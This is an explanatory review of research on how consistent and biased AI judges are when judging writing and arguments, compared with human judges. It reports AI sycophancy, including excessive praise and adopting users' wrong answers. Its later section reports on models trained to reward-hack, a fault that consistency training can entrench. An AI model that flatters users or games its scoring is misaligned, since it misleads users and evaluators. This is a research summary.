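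Four documents are too few to generalise from, so Popov ran a second study on 90 texts that models had written. This time all three judges gave slightly lower scores under a model's name than under a person's, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Popov also split the variation caused by labels into a constant part and a part that depends on the text. The constant part accounted for about 63% of the variation for GPT and Gemini but only 18% for Claude. A tester could correct for the constant part by subtracting it, but this would do little for Claude, because most of its bias differed from text to text.

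The effect of a filename can depend on how the document is sent. When Popov included the filename in the prompt, Claude gave the exam answer 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with Claude's name in it. In a small follow-up through Claude's own software, pasting in the text gave scores of 5.57 and 5.58, so the label had no effect. Uploading the text as a file gave 4.77 and 4.49, so the label slightly lowered the score. Testers should therefore send works the same way users will, or remove names from files.

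### Statements and arguments

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on statements about politics and health. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the sovereignty of Taiwan, for 4,800 statements in all. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 assessments. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

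With the source hidden, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. These high ratings are not very surprising, because the same four models had written the statements, and models tend to take moderate positions that other models seldom disagree with. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was 56%.

Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek, which a Chinese company develops, had the largest drop, about 6 points over the whole set. On international politics its ratings fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, while o3-mini's fell by less than 3. (Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which could be chance.)

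In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should be expected to support the official Chinese position. DeepSeek does not seem to be biased against Chinese authors in general, since its agreement with statements on the war in Gaza was slightly higher when they were credited to Chinese authors. Naming other nationalities could also lower agreement. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the idea did not fit the American system.

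Germani and Spitale suggest that the models work out what such a person would be likely to think and then mark the statement down for departing from it. If so, the models are judging how typical an opinion is of its author's country, which has no bearing on whether the opinion is right. These two cases are extreme examples chosen to illustrate the pattern, and the models marked most statements down far less.

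Crediting another language model had very little effect. It lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points for three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points for o3-mini. Crediting "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the same three, so part of the drop came from naming any source.

Those figures may differ so much from the 34-point effect on Queneau because the models, labels, question and form of answer were all different. A forced choice magnifies small influences when the two works are close. A judge that would score two passages 7.0 and 7.1 can reverse its choice if a label raises the lower score by 0.2 points. The models were evenly split between Queneau and GPT-4 overall, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. Someone who uses a judge to pick winners therefore has more reason to worry about labels than someone who averages its scores.

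### The user's own view

A user who asks "Is this poem any good?" may add "I wrote it", "I love it" or "I can't stand it". A model that shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want is showing sycophancy. A tester can check for this by sending the same poem with each of these remarks, with "a stranger wrote it", and with no remark. Asking for a score as well as comments helps, because a model can word criticism more gently for a nervous author and still be consistent if the score stays the same.

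Research on this began with earlier models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form writing task. They also looked at the human ratings that developers use to train assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Training a model to earn such ratings can therefore teach it to agree with users. (Developers have since trained models against this, with effects that belong to the question of making verdicts steadier.)

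It is hard to find published tests that show current models the same poem or argument and vary only the stated author or whether the user says they like it. The closest recent evidence concerns praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models praised users more than their contributions deserved, given how well each kind of user could be expected to do. The simulated users ranged from small children to professors, and their contributions included school arithmetic, moral reasoning and grand-sounding sentences with no content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said that one of these empty sentences, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," had "a poetic, contemplative quality".

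Overall, 12% of Sonnet 4.6's responses and 15% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. On moral reasoning, the figures were 42% and 54%, while Sonnet's rate on chemistry questions was 0.3%. The problem is therefore concentrated in questions without an answer key, which include judgments of poems and arguments. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of opinion. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled some of the responses agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45).

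The study did not vary whether the user was described as the sentence's author, so the high rates of praise could reflect either flattery or poor judgment. A model might praise an empty sentence just as warmly if the user said they had found it on a poster. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the same sentence with both descriptions.

The effect of a stated opinion is better documented, though for questions of fact. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a particular answer was correct. They attributed the claim either to the user or to a reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the claims were false and accompanied questions the model had previously answered correctly, while the rest were true and accompanied questions it had got wrong.

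Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time. When the claim came from a reliable source, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time and Opus only 27%, even though half of the claims were true. Opus resisted correction from both users and reliable sources, so its lower rate of adopting users' answers doesn't by itself show better judgment. Instructions that made models defer less to the user also made them less open to reliable sources.

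Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that an independent grader would see the answer and the user would not. The user's claim had about as much influence as before, which suggests that the models were giving the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, and not just telling users what they wanted to hear. This explanation is harder to confirm or rule out with a poem, because a reader's enjoyment is a little evidence that the poem is good. A small shift may therefore be reasonable, but a user who asks for an independent opinion presumably wants the model to set that evidence aside.

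Users also push back after hearing a verdict. Shapira and colleagues found the same patterns when the claim challenged an answer the model had already given. The SYCON Bench benchmark measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position when the user keeps pressing it, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). With stories, a tester could wait for the model to choose one and then reply, "I don't agree. Are you sure?"

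A verdict may change after the user objects partly by chance. To account for this, the tester can send a neutral follow-up instead, such as "Please state your final choice", and subtract the share of verdicts that change after it from the share that change after the objection. This is a fairer baseline than repeating the question in new conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer will probably stick to it more often. The user should also object whichever story the model picks. If the user objects to only one story, a model that always gives in could appear to have come to prefer the other.

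The test also needs a condition in which the model should change its mind. For example, the user could ask which of two stories is more original, then truthfully point out that the one the model chose copies its ending from a published novel. Without this condition, a model that ignores everything the user says would get a perfect score. A good judge changes its verdict in response to a relevant fact but not to bare disagreement. The difference between how often the model changes its verdict in these two cases is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

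### Pictures

There do not seem to be any published tests of how labels affect vision models' judgments of artworks. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) comes closest in subject, but it used no labels. Its vision models gave AI-generated images higher average scores for creativity than sketches by people. The sketches were sparse line drawings and the generated images were polished, so the models may have been responding to polish.

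People respond to such labels. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes how they value pictures more when they believe a human made them. The Queneau results make it plausible that vision models do too, but this is a guess. A simple test would be to show a model the same two paintings with no labels, true labels and reversed labels, after removing artists' names from the filenames and covering any signatures.

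### When a label should matter

All of this assumes that the author's identity is irrelevant, and some critics would agree that it always is. Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author" is the best-known statement of that view. The philosopher Kendall Walton defended the opposite view in "Categories of Art" (1970), arguing that a work's aesthetic qualities depend partly on where it came from.

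Walton starts from the fact that we perceive works as members of categories, such as paintings, sonnets or Cubist portraits. A feature is standard for a category if a work without it would hardly seem to belong, variable if works in the category may or may not have it, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify a work. Flatness is standard for paintings, so nobody finds a portrait strange because the sitter's face is flat. We attend to the colours and shapes, which are variable.

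He then imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. Each has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded like a relief map, with hills and jagged ridges that differ from one guernica to the next. Picasso's picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. We find it violent and full of movement, but it might well seem cold or lifeless to people who expect a work to be expressive through the shape of its surface. Different features of the same picture stand out in each society.

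Walton thinks that some categories are correct for a work and others are not. Otherwise, there would be no fact about whether *Guernica* is violent or lifeless. He says a category is more likely to be correct if the work has many of the category's standard features and few contra-standard ones, if the work is better when seen that way, if the artist meant people to see it that way, and if the artist's society recognised the category. The last two are facts about the work's origin, which looking at the work can't reveal, so someone can look closely and still misjudge it because they don't know where it came from.

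So a label can legitimately affect a judgment. Someone who reads one of Queneau's exercises alone may find it pointless, because almost nothing happens. The same reader, told that it belongs to a book that tells one anecdote 99 times, can see that the dull plot is standard and that the interest lies in how it is told. A judge asked which of two pieces is the better work of literature may reasonably change its verdict after learning this. Likewise, a judge assessing originality may reasonably change its verdict after learning when a work was made.

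Walton's argument does not excuse the models that praised "astrohelicoptering" under one label and faulted it under another. Walton holds that a feature can be a strength in one category and a weakness in another, but here the category stayed the same. The models were asked which passage better fitted a named style, and that style was science fiction under both labels. They were also given the plain version of the anecdote, which showed that both passages were retellings, so the labels added nothing about how to read either one.

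Walton's categories depend on features that people can perceive in the work, so "written by a human" isn't one of them. Authorship matters to him because it can indicate the right category, as a movement or period might. The labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" don't suggest any particular way of reading a Cockney monologue, yet they changed the verdicts about as much as Queneau's name did. Categories are hardly relevant to the lipogram, because the number of forbidden letters in it is the same whoever wrote it.

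Arguing from probability is a better defence of the models than citing Walton. A judge that can't decide which passage is the better Cockney might sensibly trust a published translator over a chatbot. The models may be doing this, but it explains the results with the original labels better than those with the later ones, where an anonymous human beat an award-winning AI. Users also didn't ask for a guess based on the author's reputation. They can make that guess themselves, and if they do so and then consult a judge that has done the same, they will count the reputation twice.

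Whether a label should matter depends on the question, and the tester should decide this before collecting any verdicts. One way to check a judge is to ask which of two labelled passages fits the style better, and also which was more original when it appeared. If the labels date the passages to 1947 and 2024, the judge should use the dates to answer the second question and ignore them for the first.

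## Comparing a model's steadiness with that of human judges

Swapping the author labels on Queneau's exercises and GPT-4's imitations shifted people's choices by 14 percentage points and models' choices by 34. Haverals and Martin could compare these figures directly because people and models answered the same question about the same pairs. Few other studies do this, so most comparisons pair a study of people with a separate study of models, and it is easy to pick two that aren't comparable.

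### What a fair comparison needs

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times at temperature 0, and the reliability of each model's marks was between 0.968 and 0.999. In older studies that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two human markers in the same subject range from 0.47 to 0.93.

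The human figures include differences of opinion between two markers, while the model figures compare each model only with itself, so these figures don't show that models are steadier than people. It would be fairer to compare a model's repeated runs with one person marking the same essay twice, and two human markers with two different models.

Someone who judges a story twice may also remember the first answer and repeat it, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer. Researchers can reduce this effect by waiting a few weeks, using too many works to remember, or hiding the repeats among other works. But waiting gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, while a model does not learn anything between two runs of the same version.

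The human and model judgments should also involve the same amount of averaging. A committee's decision pools several opinions, so it should be compared with a verdict pooled from several model samples, not with a single sample.

### The same person judging twice

In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) tested 76 people aged 3 to 99. Each person ranked four sets of eight pictures from least to most favourite: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. Two weeks later, they ranked all four sets again.

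The researchers measured how many places each picture moved on average. The table's last column converts this into the share of pairs that changed order, assuming the strength of people's preferences roughly follows a bell curve.

| Group | People | Average movement | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 places | about 39% |
| Ages 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 | about 22% |
| Ages 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 | about 25% |
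| Ages 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 | about 20% |
| Ages 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 | about 23% |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 | about 32% |
| Random rankings | – | 2.63 | 50% |

Even the undergraduates, the steadiest group, reversed about one pair in five.

Remembering the pictures probably doesn't inflate the human consistency figures much, at least with this many pictures and a gap of two weeks. Before the second ranking, the participants also had to pick out pictures they had seen the first time. The undergraduates were right 94% of the time, and the youngest and oldest groups, whose rankings were the least stable, were right 76% of the time. That pattern is consistent with memory steadying the rankings, but Pugach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease remembered the pictures far less well than healthy people of the same age but ranked them about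 as consistently.

These participants ranked the eight paintings by how much they liked them, which is not quite the same as judging quality. Someone can tire of a painting and still think it is the best.

Expert human judges are not always steadier than language models. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) analysed four years of tastings in which each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave them scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

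Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, proposed that an expert should score at least 0.7 on a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies reached that score. Some of the inconsistency may come from the surrounding wines, because a wine can taste different after a sweet one. To reproduce that effect with a model, a tester would have to insert the same story at three points in one long conversation.

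Models vary at least as much as people do. Between two of Otsuka's sessions, Grok 3 reversed about a fifth of the pairs of science fiction stories, much like the undergraduates with their pictures, and every other model except NotebookLM reversed more. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, got a worse result from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, that each scored 67 Italian student essays three times. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match, and the median was below 0.30. Three unrelated rankings would average about 0.33, so the repeated scores had almost nothing in common. (Giving many essays the same score can also lower W.)

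The models that Corsi and colleagues tested are newer and far more consistent. Across five runs, the degree class stayed the same for between 87% and 99% of assignments, depending on the model. Pugach and colleagues had students rate the attractiveness of faces twice, a week apart, and report a correlation of 0.74 between the two sets of ratings. Recent models scoring student essays are probably steadier from run to run than a person would be, but this is a guess from studies of different material, since none of them had the same people mark the same essays twice. There is no good human figure to compare with for close calls between two stories, where models often change their verdicts.

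The advantage also ends when a new model replaces the old one. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Portuguese essays 133 points lower, on a 1,000-point scale, than Sonnet 4.5 had. An assistant's scores may therefore differ after six months because the model has changed, just as a teacher's may differ because of mood.

### Different people judging the same work

Two people who each judge a work once can disagree because their tastes differ, or because one of them would have answered differently on another day. Comparing their answers can't separate the two causes.

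The best-known experiments of this kind come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. They re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version run by the 2021 chairs, in which the committees did not know which papers had a duplicate.

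| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

With the correction for chance used for Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was only about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021. Many of the papers were close calls. The organisers of each paper's review could mark a decision as one that might go the other way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted these near misses as agreement, the 2021 disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

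Individual reviewers agree with each other less than committees do. Each paper in 2014 had at least three reviewers, and a correlation of 0.55 between the average scores of two groups of three implies a correlation of about 0.29 between two individual reviewers (using the same conversion as for Otsuka's sessions).

Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. With severity removed, shared quality and particular opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. That is closer agreement than the 0.29 between committees, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and come to agree. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the analysis can't separate a reviewer's lasting taste from a passing mood.

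The steadiest models in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* changed 5% or 6% of their ratings. Comparing that with the 23% figure for the human committees would count differences between people as instability within each person.

Designers disagree even more than conference reviewers. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) published *TASTE*, a graphic-design dataset unrelated to the research-proposal benchmark of the same name. Two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos, flyers and other designs by four image generators. Each designer compared all six pairs of the four designs for each prompt. Each group covered 80 prompts for each of its criteria, and there were nine criteria in all.

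Two designers from the same group preferred the same design in about 58% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on colour harmony (55%) and highest on whether the requested text appeared correctly (61%). The five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also report that a single designer matched the group's majority 74% of the time. The designer's own vote counts towards that majority, which raises the figure. Even five people tossing coins would each match their majority 69% of the time.

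Yet each designer was consistent within a set, with no preference cycles in the released data. The designers made all six comparisons for a prompt in one sitting, continuing until their ranking was settled, so they could remember their earlier choices. A model that sees each pair in a new conversation cannot, so a fair test for cycles would give designers and models the same access to earlier answers.

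Discussion can bring human judges into closer agreement, as it did for the researchers who scored proposals for the other TASTE, and training may help too. Two trained markers differed in average severity by no more than about 1% of the scale on any of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli used. The 11 models that scored those essays were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale. Comparing the full range of 11 models with the gap between two people is unfair to the models, but their typical spread was still 8 to 15 times larger than the human gap.

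The three models in Corsi and colleagues' test agreed quite well with each other (alpha = 0.77). Even when models broadly agree on which essays are better, replacing one model with another can change how harsh the marks are far more than replacing one trained marker with another. For stories and paintings, it is still unclear whether two models agree more than two people do.

### Order

Order also affects human judges. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) examines the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, in which the judges taste every contestant's version of the same dish without knowing who made it. The judges favoured the first dish they tasted. Wine drinkers also tend to favour the first of several wines, but later performers tend to place higher in piano competitions.

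These are sequences of several items judged from memory. A model comparing two stories has both in its input, which should make the task easier, but order can still have a very large effect. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a model judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, although repeated runs were highly consistent when the order was kept the same.

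Zhu and colleagues' dataset nearly allows a direct comparison, because six small vision models judged the same pairs as the designers. When the two designs switched positions, the models still chose the same position in 44% to 87% of pairs. But the designers saw each pair in only one arrangement, so there is no human rate for comparison.

We don't yet know whether people or models are steadier when the order of a pair changes. The worst models are probably more sensitive to order than would be acceptable in a human critic, while Claude Fable 5 showed no measurable effect of order on the research proposals. To settle the question for stories, a tester could have readers judge a set of pairs, show them some of the pairs again two weeks later in the opposite order and others in the same order, and run the models on the same schedule.

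### Labels

Models and human judges have been compared directly only on labels, in the Queneau test. The models did worse, but they were older models judging variations on a single anecdote.

People also form beliefs about authorship when nobody tells them who made a work. *Beauty Is Human* analyses an online test in which 9,152 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or by AI, then named their favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for each person's tendency to answer "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4).

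This doesn't show that believing in a human artist made people like a picture more. They may have liked it first and taken that as a sign that a person made it, or noticed something in it, such as an apparent intention, that led to both answers. People also picked their favourite after making all their guesses, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already called human.

The study's reanalysis of a poetry experiment provides better evidence that labels affect people. Readers rated poems 0.81 points higher on a 7-point scale when told that named poets had written them than when told an AI program had. Readers who were told nothing rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-written. An unlabelled condition is therefore not entirely free of labels for human judges, because many of them form their own beliefs about who wrote the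 work.

The human figure of 0.81 points is nearly twice the 0.43 points by which the labels "your own" and "another language model" moved newer models' scores in Chae and colleagues' test, which also used a scale from 1 to 7. That would make newer models steadier than people, the reverse of the Queneau study's result, but the two tests used different labels, and famous poets' names may have raised the human figure. The older models were clearly less steady than people when the labels changed, but the comparison still has to be made for current models.

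### One judge with many users

Suppose 100 critics score a story written in dialect, and each has a bias of about one point out of ten. If the biases are independent, some critics score too high and others too low, so their average is typically off by only about a tenth of a point (1 divided by the square root of 100). If 100 users instead ask the same model to score the story, and the model scores stories in dialect one point too low, the average is also one point too low.

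Cortes and Lawrence make a similar argument about peer review. Since any committee will make mistakes, they suggest that varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, which could shut out the same type of paper every time. A good paper with an even chance at each of three independent committees has a one in eight chance of being rejected by all three. If the same model decides in all three places and always gives the same answer, a paper that it wrongly rejects once will also be rejected by the other two, which leaves the author worse off than with less consistent judges.

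Some of a model's biases do cancel out over many users. If users paste in two stories in random order, a preference for the first helps each story about equally often, though any one user may still get a misleading verdict. Critics' biases, meanwhile, cancel out only where critics differ. In *Beauty Is Human*, the link between liking a work and believing a human made it was stronger among people with the lowest opinion of AI art than among those with the highest (24.8 points against 16.6). But every group showed this link, so averaging over a larger crowd would not remove it.

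Consulting several models may help less than consulting several critics. In Corsi and colleagues' test, all three models marked too low or all three marked too high on 63% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 19%. The models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the human marks, since an overly generous human marker makes all three models look too harsh.

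## Making verdicts steadier, and whether that makes them better

Averaging several answers is the simplest way to steady a verdict. It reduces the effect of differences between them but doesn't change what they have in common.

Suppose a model scores stories out of 100. Its scores are 5 points too low under every condition, the wording of the question typically shifts them by another 4 points, and chance adds a scatter of 6. Independent errors combine through their squares, so a single score is typically off by about 8.8 points (the square root of 5² + 4² + 6²). Averaging 100 samples under one wording reduces the scatter to 0.6 points, but the typical error is still 6.4. If the tester spreads the same 100 samples over ten wordings, the effect of wording shrinks to about 1.3 points and the typical error to 5.2. More samples or wordings can't bring the error below 5 points, because averaging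 doesn't remove an error that is the same under every condition.

Averaging a model's verdicts over both orders of presentation also cancels position bias. It doesn't remove a bias against stories in dialect, because a model with that bias will mark them down in both orders and under every wording of the prompt.

In Sunkavalli's test, averaging repeated runs made the essay scores more repeatable, but on three of the four sets of English essays they still matched a human marker less closely than a second human marker did. Calibration did help. In this method, people score some of the essays, and the researcher uses the gap between their scores and the model's to correct the rest. Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough for most of the possible improvement. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It also removed the false 133-point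 drop that appeared when one version of Claude Sonnet replaced another.

Calibration did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays. Adding the same number of points to every score can't change which of two stories scores higher, so this kind of correction can't improve pairwise verdicts. It also needs human scores, and for fiction this means the model is corrected towards the taste of whichever readers are chosen.

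Using several models as judges should help with biases that differ between models. How much it helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If k judges make equally large errors and the average correlation between any two is ρ, their average is as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The ten open models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation (ρ) of 0.206, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than five (1 ÷ 0.206). The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391 and were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in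 the whole test.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors, so a panel of models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Both studies used questions with reference answers. Stories have no reference answers, but models can still share a taste that most readers don't have, which would make a unanimous panel look more convincing than it should.

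### Rubrics and longer reasoning

A rubric might make verdicts steadier by leaving the model less room to interpret "good" differently each time, but the verdicts can then vary with the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient changed little in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but considerably in English (0.56).

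Rubrics with several criteria are also prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression of the work influences every score. A model that rates a story's prose highly may also give it high marks for plot. Sunkavalli roughly halved this effect by scoring each criterion in a separate request. Separate requests cost more, but a user who wants to know what is wrong with a story needs scores that can differ from each other.

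Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to take into account what matters in a work, and some evidence suggests that it reduces position bias. In Norman and colleagues' test, reasoning and frontier models generally showed less of this bias than small, cheap ones. But the researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all be within 5 percentage points of an even split between positions, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was, at 3.8 points. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and DeepSeek V3.2 was 9.4.

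The effect on quality is also mixed. More reasoning effort raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE's research proposals from 48% to 60%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested 14 models from 2025 on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. At least two of three trained annotators had agreed on the better text in each pair. The models averaged 53.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

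Models trained specifically to predict preferences, and to write out reasons before choosing, did better in the same test. The best reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but the other two scored only 57% and 63%, so how that model was trained may matter more than the fact that it reasons.

### Training a model to answer alike

Averaging doesn't change the model, so it has to be repeated for every verdict. Developers can instead train the model to give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind.

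The simpler method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier. The model first answers a plain multiple-choice question. The researchers then add an irrelevant cue, such as a user saying they like one of the wrong options, and train the model to answer the altered question as it answered the plain one. Nobody has to write the answers used for training.

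The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The researchers record these numbers for the plain question, then train the model to reduce the squared differences between them and its numbers for the altered question. They compare only the numbers for the text that both prompts share at the end, because the added cue has no counterpart in the plain version.

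An earlier experiment suggested that this could work. When researchers copied a small model's internal numbers from the plain question into its processing of the altered one, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested, on exam questions not used in training.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
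|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve and gained 3 points from BCT, while its gain from ACT was small enough to be due to chance. Neither method reduced accuracy on the plain questions much. Using the model's own answers was important for this. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on plain questions fell from 90% to 66%.

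These questions had right answers, and it is less clear how to apply the method to stories. Author labels are simple to handle, because the plain prompt names no author and the altered one does. The order in which two stories are presented is harder, because neither order is the plain version. A developer could train the model towards its average preference across both orders, but if that average is 52 to 48, the training would teach it a preference it hardly has.

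*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other internal parts of the model, including the weights that determine which earlier words the model draws on. It also covers new kinds of altered prompt, such as a long conversation with a hostile, frustrated user.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. When the two conflict, training can change either one. For example, if a model's description says that it ignores who wrote a story, but the author's identity affects its verdicts, training could remove that effect or correct the description. Either change would help a user, but only removing the effect would make the verdicts steadier.

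### Training in a bad habit

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In their tests on harmful requests, they kept only examples where the model's original behaviour was safe.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained open models to have particular faults, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The faults included reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) and sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem).

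ACT cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19. BCT cut reward hacking by 49 points and raised sycophancy by 10, although the increase in sycophancy varied a lot between runs. Across all the methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models made them less sycophantic.

Africa and Mani think training for agreement affected the two faults differently because one was more uniform than the other. The models hacked rewards in many different ways, so their answers seldom agreed, and the training tended to remove the behaviour. The sycophantic answers nearly all followed the same pattern of validation and praise, which the training reinforced. Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result on sycophancy because their models usually answered the plain questions without sycophancy.

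The damage was concentrated in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback. In one comparison, sycophancy rose by 20 points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions trained to be assistants. An ordinary assistant is therefore less likely to become sycophantic this way. But the same mechanism applies to any consistent fault. If a model overrates polished prose when the prompt is plain, training it to answer other prompts the same way will make it overrate polished prose there too.

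### Are steadier judges better judges?

To test whether more consistent judgments are also better ones, researchers need works whose quality people can agree on to some extent. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected arguments about questions that have no accessible right answer but that people can make progress on by arguing, such as those in ethics or the philosophy of mind. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

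The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts that each defend a position. Expert raters scored the critiques from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness, how central the disputed point is and how strongly the critique attacks it, and then gave an overall score. Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five others rated smaller shares.

One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored it between 0 and 0.05, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought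 to do. The same raters scored it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique, the bad one, 0.9 with a confident explanation.

The raters spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their scores on a test set of 52 critiques, and nearly all their large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most of these had arisen because the raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail.

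Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of critiques of the same text with a human's. If the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, its error is the difference between the two human scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.95 and 0.05 gives an error of 0.9, while reversing 0.45 and 0.43 gives 0.02. If the model ties the pair, the error is half the difference. GPT-5 had the lowest average error of the models they tested, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. Letting models reason at length made little difference. It helped slightly in six of ten comparisons, hurt in three and changed nothing in one.

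A model can do well on this dataset partly by recognising writing style instead of judging quality, because the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

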